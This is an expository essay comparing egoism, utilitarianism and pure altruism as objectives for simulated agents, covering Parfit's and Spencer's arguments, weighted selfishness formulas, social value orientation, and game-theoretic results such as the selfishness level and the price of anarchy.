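| **Direct** | Impossible for the self-interest theory | Happens in the Prisoner's Dilemma |
| **Indirect** | Happens when being purely selfish makes someone's life worse | Happens when everyone's being purely selfish makes their lives worse |

Egoism can't be directly individually self-defeating, because an act that is best for me can't be worse for me than another act I could have done. It is directly collectively self-defeating when two egoists both defect. Each has done the best thing for itself given what the other did, but each gets 1 instead of the 3 it would have got if both had cooperated.

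Parfit illustrated indirect individual self-defeat with a man whose car breaks down in the desert at night. The man offers a stranger a reward for driving him home, to be paid when they arrive. But he never does what he believes will be worse for himself, and once home he would have no selfish reason to pay. Because he can't lie convincingly, the driver realises this and leaves him there. If he had been someone who kept his promises, he would have been rescued.

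Parfit accepted that the self-interest theory is sometimes indirectly self-defeating, but denied that this refutes it. The theory does not require people to be purely selfish. If being trustworthy would make someone's life go better, the theory gives them a reason to become trustworthy.

Gauthier thought that if it is rational to become a cooperator, it is also rational to cooperate when the time comes. Parfit disagreed, because he thought it could be rational to make oneself act irrationally. In one of his examples, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens a safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so that threats no longer work on him. It is rational for him to take the drug, even though he then acts irrationally. In the same way, it might be rational to become someone who would pay the driver, although paying would be irrational according to the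 self-interest theory. Parfit seems right that a good reason for acquiring a disposition needn't be a good reason for every act it leads to.

He also denied that direct collective self-defeat refutes the self-interest theory, because it is a theory of individual rationality, about what each person has most reason to do given their options. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting is still each egoist's best choice. The theory would fail on its own terms only if it were a code for the group. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Parfit's main arguments against rational egoism instead concern its treatment of time and personal identity.

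Parfit judged moral theories differently, because a morality is supposed to work when everyone follows it. Everyday morality, which gives parents special duties to their own children, can fail this test. Suppose two parents can each save either their own child from a small harm or the other's child from a larger one. If both put their own child first, both children suffer the larger harm. Parfit concluded that everyday morality needs revising for such cases. His defence of the self-interest theory is therefore less useful for defending ethical egoism, which is supposed to be a morality.

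### Pure altruism among altruists

Herbert Spencer argued in *The Data of Ethics* (1879) that in a society of pure altruists, each person would have to be extremely unselfish when giving and extremely selfish when accepting other people's sacrifices, because giving requires someone to receive. Suppose two hungry altruists have one meal between them. The first offers it to the second, who must refuse because it considers only the first one's hunger. The second then offers it back, and the first refuses for the same reason, so neither eats. If both were egoists, at least one of them would eat.

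An altruist can sometimes accept a gift for other people's sake, as a doctor might accept a meal to keep up the strength to treat patients. But an altruist has no such reason when only the recipient would benefit. The altruists could agree on a rule, such as giving food to whoever is hungrier, but the hungrier one would then have to put its own need above its neighbour's lesser one. In effect, they would be sharing like utilitarians. Spencer's problem also disappears if some members are egoists, who will accept everything they are offered, or if recipients cannot refuse, as in the donation game.

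The demandingness objection is that a doctrine requires too much of people. Philosophers usually direct it at utilitarianism and similar theories. Peter Singer argued in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972) that if we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. In a world with severe poverty, this would require most well-off people to give away much more than they do. Pure altruism is even more demanding. Singer's principle allows people to stop giving when they would have to sacrifice something as important as what the gift would prevent, but a pure altruist can't stop there because it gives its own losses no weight.

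Defenders of demanding theories have several replies:

- **The demands may be correct.** Ordinary morality may simply be too comfortable. This is a reasonable answer when a small sacrifice would save a life, but it is much less convincing when a large sacrifice would bring a tiny benefit.
- **Each person need only do a fair share.** Philip Pettit argued that someone who is one of millions able to help has a more limited duty than someone who is the only possible rescuer. If everyone did contribute, each person's share of famine relief might be quite small. But pure altruism doesn't end when the famine does, because there is nearly always some further way to benefit others.
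- **People have special reasons to pursue their own projects.** Thomas Nagel argued that these reasons can sometimes outweigh the general good. Shelly Kagan objected that this seems to make it irrational to sacrifice one's projects voluntarily, when we normally think people may do so. In any case, a pure altruist can't use Nagel's reply without giving its own interests some weight.

Some versions of the objection depend on human psychology, for example the claim that nobody could care equally about distant strangers. These versions don't apply to a simulated agent, which can follow whatever objective its designer gives it, but the problem of large sacrifices for small benefits still applies.

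Broad (1971), in *Self and others*, considered how doctrines of self-sacrifice would affect societies in conflict. He thought a society whose members would make sacrifices for their own group would tend to defeat both a society whose members would not and one whose members were as ready to sacrifice themselves for outsiders as for one another. After a long period of conflict, most of the surviving societies would encourage self-sacrifice for the group and discourage it for outsiders.

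Broad offered this as a plausible story, not as historical evidence. It depends on there being rival societies, because an isolated society of universal altruists would have no outsiders to exploit it. The argument counts against utilitarians as well as pure altruists, since utilitarians give outsiders the same weight as members of their own society. But Broad's purpose was to defend impartial morality. If societies with limited altruism tend to outlast their rivals, limited altruism would seem right to most people, so its popularity is weak evidence that it is true.

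### Two people in the donation game

In the donation game, an agent that gives loses c and the other agent gains b. Egoism and altruism can each leave everyone worse off in this game. An egoist never gives because it considers only its own loss, while a pure altruist always gives because it considers only the other agent's gain. A utilitarian considers both and gives when b is greater than c.

| Both agents are | Help is cheap (b = 3, c = 1) | Help is expensive (b = 1, c = 3) |
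|---|---|---|
| Egoists | 0 each | 0 each |
| Utilitarians | +2 each | 0 each |
| Pure altruists | +2 each | −2 each |

When helping gives the recipient more points than the helper loses, the egoists each miss out on 2 points by not helping each other. When the helper loses 3 points and the recipient gains only 1, the altruists still help each other, and each ends up with 1 − 3 = −2 points.

The altruists fail even by their own standard, because each aims to make the other's payoff as high as possible, but both get −2 when they would have got 0 if neither had given. Pure altruism is directly collectively self-defeating in this case, just as egoism is when giving takes less from the giver than it adds to the recipient. Utilitarianism avoids both failures in this game because the agents share the aim of raising the total payoff and give only when doing so raises it.

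Suppose an altruist is paired with an egoist, and helping takes more points from the giver than it adds to the recipient. The altruist helps and ends with −3, while the egoist gives nothing and ends with +1. Since 1 is the highest payoff either agent can get in this game, the egoist has fully achieved its aim. So has the altruist, which wanted the egoist to do as well as possible. Yet the pair has lost 2 points in total. Because agents can fully achieve their own objectives while the group does badly, a simulation needs to measure group welfare separately.

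These arguments lead to two predictions that a simulation could test. When recipients gain more from help than helpers lose, a population of egoists should have a lower total payoff than one of utilitarians or pure altruists. The gap should shrink if the egoists meet repeatedly or face fines for refusing to help. When helpers lose more than recipients gain, a population of pure altruists should have a lower total payoff than one of egoists or utilitarians, and some of the altruists may die if they need their payoffs to survive. Testing both predictions requires a world where the recipient's gain is sometimes larger and sometimes smaller than the helper's loss. If it is always larger, pure altruists and utilitarians will behave identically in the donation game, because the altruists will never have the chance to make a wasteful sacrifice.

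## How the doctrines are written as objectives

A programmer can write egoism, utilitarianism and altruism with one formula that divides an agent's concern between itself and others:

objective = s × own payoff + (1 − s) × others' payoffs.

The selfishness factor s runs from 0 to 1. At s = 1 the objective includes only the agent's own payoff, so the agent is an ethical egoist. At s = 0 it includes only the others' payoffs, so the agent is an altruist in the strict sense. At s = 0.5 the objective is half the total payoff, which ranks options in the same order as the total, so the agent chooses as a utilitarian would.

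*The Need for Greed in Artificial Decisionmakers* (Kremer-Herman and Gupta) uses these three settings for agents that apply a coded version of Jeremy Bentham's method of adding up pleasures and pains. Other researchers' scales look similar but stop earlier. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (Xu, Braud and colleagues, 2026) starts from an agent that maximises (1 − α) × its own payoff + α × everyone's total. Because the total includes the agent's own payoff, that payoff has a weight of 1 and each other agent's payoff has a weight of α. In the terms used here, s = 1/(1 + α) (own conversion). Setting α to 1 gives s = 0.5, so the agent at the "altruistic" end of that scale is a utilitarian.

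Language-model agents usually receive their objective in words. For example, *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (Slumbers, Leibo and Janssen, 2025) described some players as generous and selfless and others as self-centred.

### When a weighted agent gives

In the donation game, giving costs the donor c and brings the other agent b. It therefore changes the donor's objective by (1 − s)b − s·c, and the donor gives when

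(1 − s)b > s·c.

In other words, s must be below b/(b + c). When b = 3 and c = 1, every agent with s below 0.75 gives. When b = 1 and c = 3, only agents with s below 0.25 do.

At s = 1, 0.5 and 0, the rule gives the choices of the egoist, the utilitarian and the altruist. Any agent with s between 0.25 and 0.75 makes the same choices as the utilitarian in the two cases, giving when it would lose little and refusing when it would lose a lot.

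### The same trade-off as an angle

Psychologists usually describe the trade-off as an angle, called social value orientation or SVO. *The dual-process approach to human sociality* (2019) traces the geometry to Griesinger and Livingston in 1973. They drew a person's own payoff on the horizontal axis and another person's on the vertical axis. A person with angle θ weights their own payoff by cos θ and the other's by sin θ. Only the ratio of the two weights affects choices, so the conversion is

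tan θ = (1 − s)/s.

An egoist is at 0°, a utilitarian at 45° and an altruist at 90°. An agent with s = 0.75 is at about 18°, and one with s = 0.25 is at about 72°. A negative angle represents a competitor who would accept a loss to make someone else lose more. In terms of s, this would require a value above 1.

The usual bands come from *Measuring Social Value Orientation* (Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf, 2011). In their test, the SVO Slider Measure, people make six choices about dividing money between themselves and another person. The angle is calculated from the ratio of the average amounts for each person, after subtracting 50 from both averages.

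| Type | Slider angle | Selfishness factor with that angle (own conversion) |
|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | above 57.15° | below 0.39 |
| Prosocial | 22.45° to 57.15° | 0.39 to 0.71 |
| Individualistic | −12.04° to 22.45° | 0.71 to 1.27 |
| Competitive | below −12.04° | above 1.27 |

The boundaries look odd because each lies halfway between the scores of two neighbouring ideal types, and the six choices don't cover all directions evenly. For example, someone who always gives the other person as much as possible scores 61.39° rather than 90°.

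The bands describe test scores, so they can mislabel a programmed agent. An agent with s = 0.35 has an angle of about 62°, which falls in the altruistic band, but it would score 52.9° on the test and count as prosocial (own calculation from the six choices). The angle also fixes what a programmed agent is trying to achieve, whereas it only weakly predicted cooperation in people. When Murphy and colleagues had 100 people take the test and then play a single Prisoner's Dilemma, the correlation between angle and cooperation was 0.24.

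Researchers have written SVO into learning agents in two ways, and the same angle θ can produce a different doctrine in each. In *Warmth and competence in human-agent cooperation* (2022) and *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023), an agent's reward is cos θ times its own payoff plus sin θ times the average of the others' payoffs. In *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* (2020), each agent receives its full payoff minus a penalty that grows as the actual split between itself and the others moves away from its target angle.

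If an agent with a target angle of 45° receives 3 points and the others average 3, it incurs no penalty. If the others' average then rises to 5, the angle becomes 59° and the agent is penalised, even though nobody has lost anything. Under the direct version, the same change would raise the agent's objective. The penalty version therefore expresses a preference for a particular split rather than for other agents' welfare.

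### Adding up the others or averaging them

With more than one other agent, "others' payoffs" can refer to their sum or their mean. Kremer-Herman and Gupta use the sum, so at s = 0.5 every individual counts equally. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) uses the mean. Each agent keeps a share s of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others.

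With the mean, an agent at s = 0.5 gives itself as much weight as all the others put together. If there are n others, each gets a weight of (1 − s)/n. Equal regard for each person requires this to equal s, so

s = 1/(n + 1).

In a group of seven, that is about 0.14. Willis and colleagues state the same result as 1/n because their n includes the agent itself.

One of their test games shows how much the choice can matter. Five agents forage for mushrooms. A red mushroom gives 1 point to whoever eats it, a green one gives 2 points shared among all five, and a blue one gives 3 points shared among the four agents who didn't eat it. The last two columns show how an agent with s = 0.5 would rate each mushroom if it ignored the effect on regrowth (own calculation).

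| Mushroom | Eater gets | Each other agent gets | Objective using the sum | Objective using the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Green | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Blue | 0 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.375 |

An agent that uses the sum eats the blue mushroom, which adds the most to the total, while one that uses the mean eats the red one, as an egoist would. The designer would have to lower s to 0.2 to make the averaging agent a utilitarian.

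Replacing s with ns/(ns + 1 − s) converts results that use the mean to the sum version. A setting of 0.5 with the mean is equivalent to 0.8 with the sum in a group of five, and to 0.99 in a group of 100. A simulation of 100 "half-selfish" agents might therefore contain near-egoists or utilitarians, depending on whether the code uses the mean or the sum.

Using the sum can lead agents that are meant to be mostly selfish to make large sacrifices when the group is large. In a group of 100, an agent with s = 0.9 would give up as much as 11 points to give each of the others 1 point, because the 99 small gains add up. With the mean, it would give up only about 0.11 points.

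The egoist and the altruist each make the same choices whether their objective uses the sum or the mean, as long as the group's membership is fixed. If agents can die, however, an altruist that maximises the mean has a perverse incentive. If one neighbour has 5 points and another has 1, the death of the poorer one would raise the mean from 3 to 5 but lower the sum from 6 to 5.

### Who counts

The formula must also define which agents count as others. These might be every agent in the world, only those within sight, only relatives, or only members of the same group. Kremer-Herman and Gupta's agents count whoever is most affected by the action they are considering.

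A more flexible method gives each pair of agents its own weight. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) does this with a matrix of the shares of reward that each player passes to every other player. The weight on B's payoff in A's objective is then the share that B passes to A. If no one outside A's family passes reward to A, A is at most a kin altruist.

Shortening the list can make a utilitarian act almost like an egoist. Suppose the mushroom eater uses the sum with s = 0.5 but counts only one of the other four agents. The blue mushroom is now worth 0.375 to it and the red one 0.5, so it eats the red one. If it counts two others, the blue mushroom is worth 0.75 and it switches back. An altruist with s = 0 would eat the blue mushroom even if it counted only one neighbour. But a low s doesn't protect agents who aren't on the list, so this altruist would also accept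 any loss to the three it left out.

*Interdependent Altruistic Preference Models* (Simon, Saari and Keller, 2020) describes another objective, in which each person cares about the group as a whole and not directly about its members. In the paper's example, a group of volunteers is choosing its next activity. The group's success depends partly on advancing its cause and partly on whether the volunteers are happy enough to keep working. Members with this objective care about one another's happiness only as far as it helps the group succeed.

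### Caring about payoffs or about satisfaction

So far, agents that care about others have cared about what those others receive. An agent might instead care about how satisfied others are, and their satisfaction may depend on how others are doing. In *Love and Spaghetti*, a paper by the economist Theodore Bergstrom, Romeo and Juliet love spaghetti and each other. If Romeo enjoys his dinner, Juliet is pleased, which pleases Romeo, and so on.

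Bergstrom (1999), in *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions*, studied when such a loop settles on definite preferences about who gets what. Let x₁ and x₂ be the two agents' payoffs and U₁ and U₂ their satisfaction, and give both agents the same s:

U₁ = s·x₁ + (1 − s)·U₂

U₂ = s·x₂ + (1 − s)·U₁

Substituting the second equation into the first gives

U₁ = s·x₁ + s(1 − s)·x₂ + (1 − s)²·U₁.

Moving the last term to the left leaves U₁ multiplied by 1 − (1 − s)², which equals s(2 − s). Dividing both sides by this gives

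U₁ = [x₁ + (1 − s)·x₂] / (2 − s).

Simon and colleagues derive a more general version in which the two agents can have different weights, and the formula above is the case where the weights are equal.

At s = 0.5, the loop gives Romeo's own payoff a weight of 2/3 and Juliet's a weight of 1/3. An extra point for Romeo raises his satisfaction by 1/2 directly, by 1/8 through Juliet's pleasure at his pleasure, by 1/32 on the next pass, and so on, for a total of 2/3. An agent that seems to weigh itself and its partner equally therefore acts as if s were 0.67.

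As s falls, the two weights approach 1/2 each. The two agents can range from egoists to near-utilitarians, but neither ever puts the other's payoff above its own. They give when (1 − s)b > c (own calculation), so they never give when the giver loses more (c) than the recipient gains (b). Mutual concern for satisfaction thus prevents the wasteful sacrifices that pure altruists make in such cases.

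At s = 0 the equations reduce to U₁ = U₂ and U₂ = U₁, which any number satisfies. This is an algebraic form of Spencer's problem of two altruists with one meal. Each wants only what would satisfy the other, so neither has a preference about who eats. If just one of them puts some weight on its own payoff, the equations have a unique solution again, and both agents want that one to eat.

The weights also need a limit. Simon and colleagues give the example of two people who each add twice the other's satisfaction to their own payoff. Their satisfaction would grow forever, and in the only consistent solution, each person becomes less satisfied as payoffs rise. Summing the others' satisfaction instead of averaging it can cause the same problem in larger groups. With three agents who all have s = 0.5, for example, the equations have no solution unless the payoffs total zero (own calculation).

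Some decision theorists reject this kind of objective because it seems to count the same pleasure twice. Simon and colleagues reply that solving the equations together avoids an endless count, and that satisfaction better describes what altruistic people care about. Payoffs seem the safer choice for a simulation because they allow pure altruism and preserve the plain meaning of s.

### Objectives that resemble altruism

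#### Inequity aversion

The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed an objective that penalises inequality. For two agents it is

U₁ = x₁ − α × max(x₂ − x₁, 0) − β × max(x₁ − x₂, 0).

The α term penalizes the agent for being behind, and the β term penalizes it for being ahead. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) calls these penalties envy and guilt. In larger groups, the objective averages the penalties over all the other agents.

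An inequity-averse agent can look altruistic when it is ahead, because its objective is then (1 − β)x₁ + βx₂, the weighted formula with s = 1 − β. When it is behind, its objective is (1 + α)x₁ − αx₂ (own rearrangement), so it gains from the other agent's losses, as a competitor does. With α = 0.5, it would rather both agents had 3 than have 3 itself while the other had 5, whereas an altruist would prefer the second outcome.

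#### Warm glow

In a 1990 article on donations to public goods, the economist James Andreoni developed a theory of "warm-glow giving", in which people value the act of giving itself. A simple version for the donation game adds a bonus g to the agent's own payoff whenever it gives. The agent then gives when g is greater than c, regardless of how much the gift helps.

Simon and colleagues distinguish the warm glow of giving from pure altruism, which values the other person's well-being. A pure altruist gains as much when somebody else feeds a hungry neighbour as when it does so itself. An agent that values only the glow gains nothing when somebody else does the feeding, and it may keep giving to a neighbour who has already eaten.

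#### A shared team reward

Designers can also give every agent the group's total or average payoff as its reward. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* calls a reward proportional to the group's average "equivalent to altruism", but the average includes the agent's own payoff. The objective is therefore utilitarian. Unlike a pure altruist, an agent that maximizes it would not give up more payoff than the others gain.

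A team reward also makes it hard for a learning agent to determine how much its own actions contributed to the total, and Willis and colleagues note that this may lead to "lazy" agents.

#### Nash-product fairness

One objective multiplies the agents' payoffs together instead of adding them. Maximising the product is the same as maximising the sum of the payoffs' logarithms, which is how Xu and colleagues build their "fair altruistic utility". They object that adding payoffs can justify extreme sacrifices, such as requiring a healthy person to donate a kidney to a stranger.

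Suppose an agent can either give itself and another agent 3 points each, or give itself 1 point and the other agent 8. An altruist and a utilitarian both choose the second option. An agent that maximises the Nash product, the two payoffs multiplied together, chooses the first, because the products are 9 and 8. This agent counts its own payoff and gives more weight to whichever agent has least, including itself.

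The logarithm is defined only for positive payoffs, so it can't be applied to the lone giver's payoff of −c in the donation game. Xu and colleagues' general definition first subtracts the lowest possible payoff from every payoff. This makes the worst payoff zero, which still has no logarithm, so their analysis of particular games assumes that all payoffs are positive.

*Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* keeps altruism and fairness apart by giving each its own setting:

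U = [s × own^ρ + (1 − s) × other^ρ]^(1/ρ).

The formula reduces to the plain weighted objective at ρ = 1, so agents are indifferent to inequality at that value, not at ρ = 0 as the paper describes them. As ρ falls towards 0, the formula approaches a weighted product, and as ρ falls without limit, it approaches the lower of the two payoffs. At s = 0, only the other agent's payoff remains, whatever the value of ρ, so lowering ρ does not make the agent more concerned with fairness.

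### What an agent needs to know about others

These objectives require different amounts of information, which limits where each can be used.

| Objective | Information needed to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Egoism | Own payoff |
| Weighted sum | Own payoff and the total for the others who count |
| Weighted mean | The same, plus the number of others |
| Satisfaction | Everyone's payoffs and how much weight each agent puts on the others |
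| Inequity aversion | Each agent's payoff separately |
| Warm glow | Own payoff and own gifts |
| Team reward | The group's total or average |
| Nash product | Each agent's payoff, or the product of the others', with a meaningful zero |

An egoist may need to know about others to predict how they will respond, but it doesn't need their payoffs to evaluate an outcome. The weighted objective also assumes that one agent's point is worth as much as another's. Doubling B's points may change a utilitarian's choice, but it doesn't change the ranking by Nash product because every product doubles.

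A simulation can give each agent the others' payoffs, but Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) point out in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* that this information is rarely available elsewhere. Self-driving cars from different manufacturers, for instance, have no reason to report their objectives to one another. In the paper, each agent sees what the others observe and do during training, but not their rewards. It learns to predict its own reward from its own experience, then uses the same model to estimate what it would have received in another agent's place. Agents trained this way learned to cooperate in three simulated social dilemmas.

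The estimate is accurate only if the agents are rewarded for the same things. An agent rewarded for apples will overestimate how much it helps by leaving them for one that is not. Payoffs in these games also arrive at different times, so Mohamed and colleagues compare running totals in which older rewards gradually fade. An agent that has just cleaned the river still looks badly off by this measure, even though it will soon have apples to eat, so one version of their method adds a forecast of future rewards.

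## What game theory proves about selfish and altruistic players

Once egoism and altruism are written as formulas, we can work out what agents will do in a simple game without running a simulation. In some games, a little concern for others is enough to secure cooperation, but in others, more concern can keep everyone stuck in a worse outcome.

### Cooperation thresholds in the Prisoner's Dilemma

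Suppose two agents with the same selfishness factor s play one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. If B cooperates, cooperating lowers A's payoff from 5 to 3 and raises B's from 0 to 3, so A cooperates when 3(1 − s) > 2s, which means s < 0.6. If B defects, cooperating lowers A's payoff from 1 to 0 and raises B's from 1 to 5, so A cooperates when 4(1 − s) > s, which means s < 0.8.

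| Both agents' s | Best reply to a cooperator | Best reply to a defector | Payoffs in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.6 | Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 and 3 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | Defect | Cooperate | 5 and 0 |
| Above 0.8 | Defect | Defect | 1 and 1 |

The donation game, by contrast, has only one threshold, b/(b + c).

When s is between 0.6 and 0.8, each agent prefers to do the opposite of the other. With s = 0.7, an agent facing a cooperator rates defection at 3.5 and cooperation at 3. Facing a defector, it rates cooperation at 1.5 and defection at 1. The two agents need some way to settle who cooperates. Without one, they can still play an equilibrium in which each cooperates with probability 4 − 5s. With s = 0.7, that probability is 0.5, and each agent gets 2.25 points on average.

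Lowering s from 0.9 to 0.7 can turn two defectors into an exploiter and a cooperator, which raises the total payoff but leaves the worst-off agent with less.

### The selfishness level

In *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, Apt and Schäfer (2011) measure how much concern for the group a game requires. They add α times the group's total payoff to each player's own payoff. The game's selfishness level is the smallest α at which some outcome with the highest possible total is a Nash equilibrium.

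In our Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation has the highest total, 6. An agent values mutual cooperation at 3 + 6α and defecting against a cooperator at 5 + 5α. The agent has no reason to defect if α is at least 2, so the selfishness level is 2. This equals the defector's gain (2 points) divided by the group's loss (1 point), a ratio Apt and Schäfer call the appeal factor. If only one outcome has the highest total, the selfishness level is the largest appeal factor of any profitable move away from that outcome.

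This objective gives the agent's own payoff a weight of 1 + α and everyone else's a weight of α, so

s = (1 + α)/(1 + 2α).

A level of 2 corresponds to s = 0.6, the lower threshold in the table. As α grows, s approaches 0.5 but never drops below it. The scale therefore runs from egoists towards utilitarians and leaves out pure altruists.

Group size can change the level a lot, in either direction. When each of n cooperators sacrifices c to give b to every other player, the level is c/(b(n − 1) − c). With b = 3 and c = 1, it is 0.5 for two players but only about 0.003 for 100, because each sacrifice helps 99 others. In the public goods game with multiplier m, the level is (1 − m/n)/(m − 1). With m = 2, it rises from 0.5 for four players to 0.98 for 100, because each contributor gets back a smaller share of their own contribution while the group's total gain from it stays the same.

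In a commons game, the selfishness level can be infinite. In Apt and Schäfer's version, each player takes a fraction of a resource and receives that fraction times the share that remains. The total payoff is highest when the players together take half. Suppose two players take 0.25 each. If one takes 0.01 more, it gains 0.0024 and the group loses 0.0001, a ratio of 24. If it takes 0.001 more, the ratio is 249. The ratio grows without limit as the extra amount shrinks, so no finite α removes every incentive to take more.

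Altruism can still help when the level is infinite. If neither player exhausts the resource, two egoists take two-thirds of it between them and get 89% of the best possible total. Two players with s = 0.6 take 55% of it and get 99% (own calculation). Two pure altruists may leave the resource untouched and so get nothing.

The selfishness level also depends only on the best equilibrium, and a game may have others. Suppose two agents get 1 point each if both choose A, and nothing otherwise. The selfishness level is 0, because both choosing A is already an equilibrium. But both choosing B is also an equilibrium, however altruistic the agents are, because neither agent can raise either score by switching alone.

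### The price of anarchy

The price of anarchy measures how bad an equilibrium can get. It is the total cost in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost, so a value of 3 means the total cost may be three times as high as necessary. For games with payoffs, it is the highest possible total payoff divided by the total in the worst equilibrium. In our Prisoner's Dilemma, it is 6/2 = 3 for egoists and 1 for agents with s below 0.6, so altruism improves the worst equilibrium in this game.

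Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011), in *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games*, showed that altruism does not always help. In their model, each player minimises (1 − α) × its own cost + α × everyone's total cost. As on Xu and colleagues' scale, s = 1/(1 + α), and the "entirely altruistic" player, with α = 1, is a utilitarian. They studied four kinds of game:

- **Linear congestion games:** players choose routes, and the delay on each road rises in a straight line with the number of users.
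- **Cost-sharing games:** players choose facilities, and the users of each facility split its fixed cost equally.
- **Valid utility games:** players choose resources, such as sites to build on. Each additional resource adds less to the group's total than it would have added to a smaller collection, and each player earns at least what it contributes.
- **Symmetric singleton congestion games:** every player chooses one road from the same list, again with straight-line delays.

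| Game | Price of anarchy | Egoists (α = 0) | Utilitarians (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear congestion | (5 + 4α)/(2 + α) | 2.5 | 3 |
| Cost-sharing, n players | n/(1 − α) | n | No limit |
| Valid utility | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Symmetric singleton congestion | 4/(3 + α) | 1.33 | 1 |

The first formula is (4 + s)/(1 + s) when written in terms of s. Caragiannis and colleagues had already derived the formulas for the two congestion games. Chen and colleagues extended the first formula to players with unequal altruism and to broader kinds of equilibrium.

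#### Three drivers and six roads

An example from Chen and colleagues shows how altruism can do harm. Three drivers each have a direct route, with one main road and one side road that no other driver's direct route uses. Each driver can also take a detour along the other two drivers' main roads and one of their side roads, a different one for each driver. In the version for utilitarians, every main road takes 2 minutes per driver using it, and every side road takes 1.

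| | Driver 1 | Driver 2 | Driver 3 | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All take direct routes | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| All take detours | 9 | 9 | 9 | 27 |
| Only driver 1 switches to its direct route | 8 | 9 | 10 | 27 |

Suppose all three are taking detours. An egoist would switch to the direct route to save a minute. That route is quicker for each driver whatever the others do, so three egoists would all take it and reach the best possible total (own calculation). A utilitarian has no reason to switch alone, because the total would stay at 27. A pure altruist has a reason not to switch, because switching would add a minute to driver 3's trip. If any two drivers switched together, the total would fall to 21, but an equilibrium only requires that no driver can gain by switching alone.

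The damage can be much greater in cost-sharing games. Suppose ten neighbours with α = 0.5 (s = 0.67) all use a generator that costs 20, paying 2 each, when they could all use one that costs 1. A neighbour who moved to the cheap generator would save 1, but the total would rise from 20 to 21 because the others would still pay for the expensive one. At this level of altruism, the saving and the rise in the total cancel out, so nobody moves. An egoist would move, but utilitarians would stay however much the expensive generator cost, so their price of anarchy has no limit.

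Chen and colleagues explain that one player's move can affect many others, so altruists reject some moves that would benefit themselves. This makes more outcomes stable, and the extra equilibria include both good and bad ones. In linear congestion games, the cost of the *best* equilibrium is at most 2/(1 + α) times the lowest possible cost. This bound falls from 2 for egoists (α = 0) to 1 for utilitarians (α = 1).

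The price of anarchy is therefore a poor guide to what usually happens. Three utilitarian drivers who start on their direct routes will stay there, and a simulation that always starts that way will never reach the bad equilibrium. The formulas also describe the worst network of each kind, so the rise from 2.5 to 3 doesn't mean that altruism would make traffic 20% slower in an ordinary city.

#### Mixed traffic

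When every driver picks one road from the same list, altruism lowers even the worst-case ratio, the price of anarchy. Chen and colleagues prove that if a fraction f of the drivers are utilitarians and the rest are egoists, this ratio is at most (4 − 2f)/(3 − f), or 1.2 when half are utilitarians. The result assumes that each driver settles on one road. If drivers choose at random, the ratio can come arbitrarily close to 2 at any level of altruism.

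A mix of altruistic and selfish traffic can cause worse congestion than entirely selfish traffic on networks where routes share roads. Brown (2020), in *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games*, showed this for networks built by joining roads end to end or side by side, treating traffic as a continuous flow in which no single driver has a noticeable effect. The altruistic traffic might be benevolent self-driving cars, for example. The worst-case harm was greatest when half the traffic was altruistic, and it vanished as the altruistic share approached zero or one. Hill and Brown (2024), in *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games*, then studied when altruists are certain to reduce congestion on such networks.

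#### Social contribution games

*Bounding the Inefficiency of Altruism Through Social Contribution Games* (Rahn and Schäfer, 2013) offers an explanation for why altruism affects some games and not others. In a social contribution game, each player's cost equals what its presence adds to the group's total cost. The rest of the total is what the others' cost would have been without that player, so the player cannot change it. Caring about the others therefore does not change its choices, and altruism leaves the price of anarchy unchanged.

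An ordinary driver's own delay is less than the total delay the driver adds, because each driver also slows others down. Rahn and Schäfer proved that if no player's own cost exceeds what that player adds to the total cost, the price of anarchy can't exceed the bound for the matching social contribution game, however altruistic the players are. For linear congestion games, this limit is 17/3, or about 5.67, even if each player cares about different people to different degrees. Chen and colleagues' formula for unequal altruism allows a ratio of up to 7.

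Cost-sharing games don't meet this condition. A neighbour who joins an existing generator pays a share of its cost but doesn't increase the total. The ceiling therefore doesn't apply, which fits with the unlimited losses utilitarians can suffer in these games.

### When contracts are not enough

Hobbes's solution to the Prisoner's Dilemma was to leave people selfish and punish defectors. Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026) prove in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* that, under certain assumptions, no system of contracts, fines and rewards can make selfish agents do as well as possible. In their example, two firms use AI agents to develop software together. A contract can require both agents to contribute, but if nobody can observe how hard they work, each does better by making little effort.

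#### The theorem

The proof starts from a set of possible situations, each with its own payoffs. A contract must apply the same rules to all situations it cannot distinguish, even if different actions would be best in them. Huang and colleagues assume that every permitted contract leaves some chance of a situation in which no outcome with the highest total payoff is a Nash equilibrium for selfish agents. In that situation, selfish agents in equilibrium must fall short of the highest total, so their expected loss is greater than zero. It is at least the probability of the rarest situation times the smallest possible shortfall. If these are 0.1 and 2 points, the agents lose at least 0.2 points on average.

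The conclusion follows almost immediately from the assumption, so the theorem's importance depends on how realistic the assumption is. Huang and colleagues show that the assumption holds in two kinds of dilemma where an agent always gains by defecting. In one, an agent can defect without changing the evidence the contract relies on. In the other, the gain from defecting is larger than the biggest penalty the contract can impose. For example, a fine of 1 point wouldn't stop an egoist from defecting against a cooperator for an extra 2 points.

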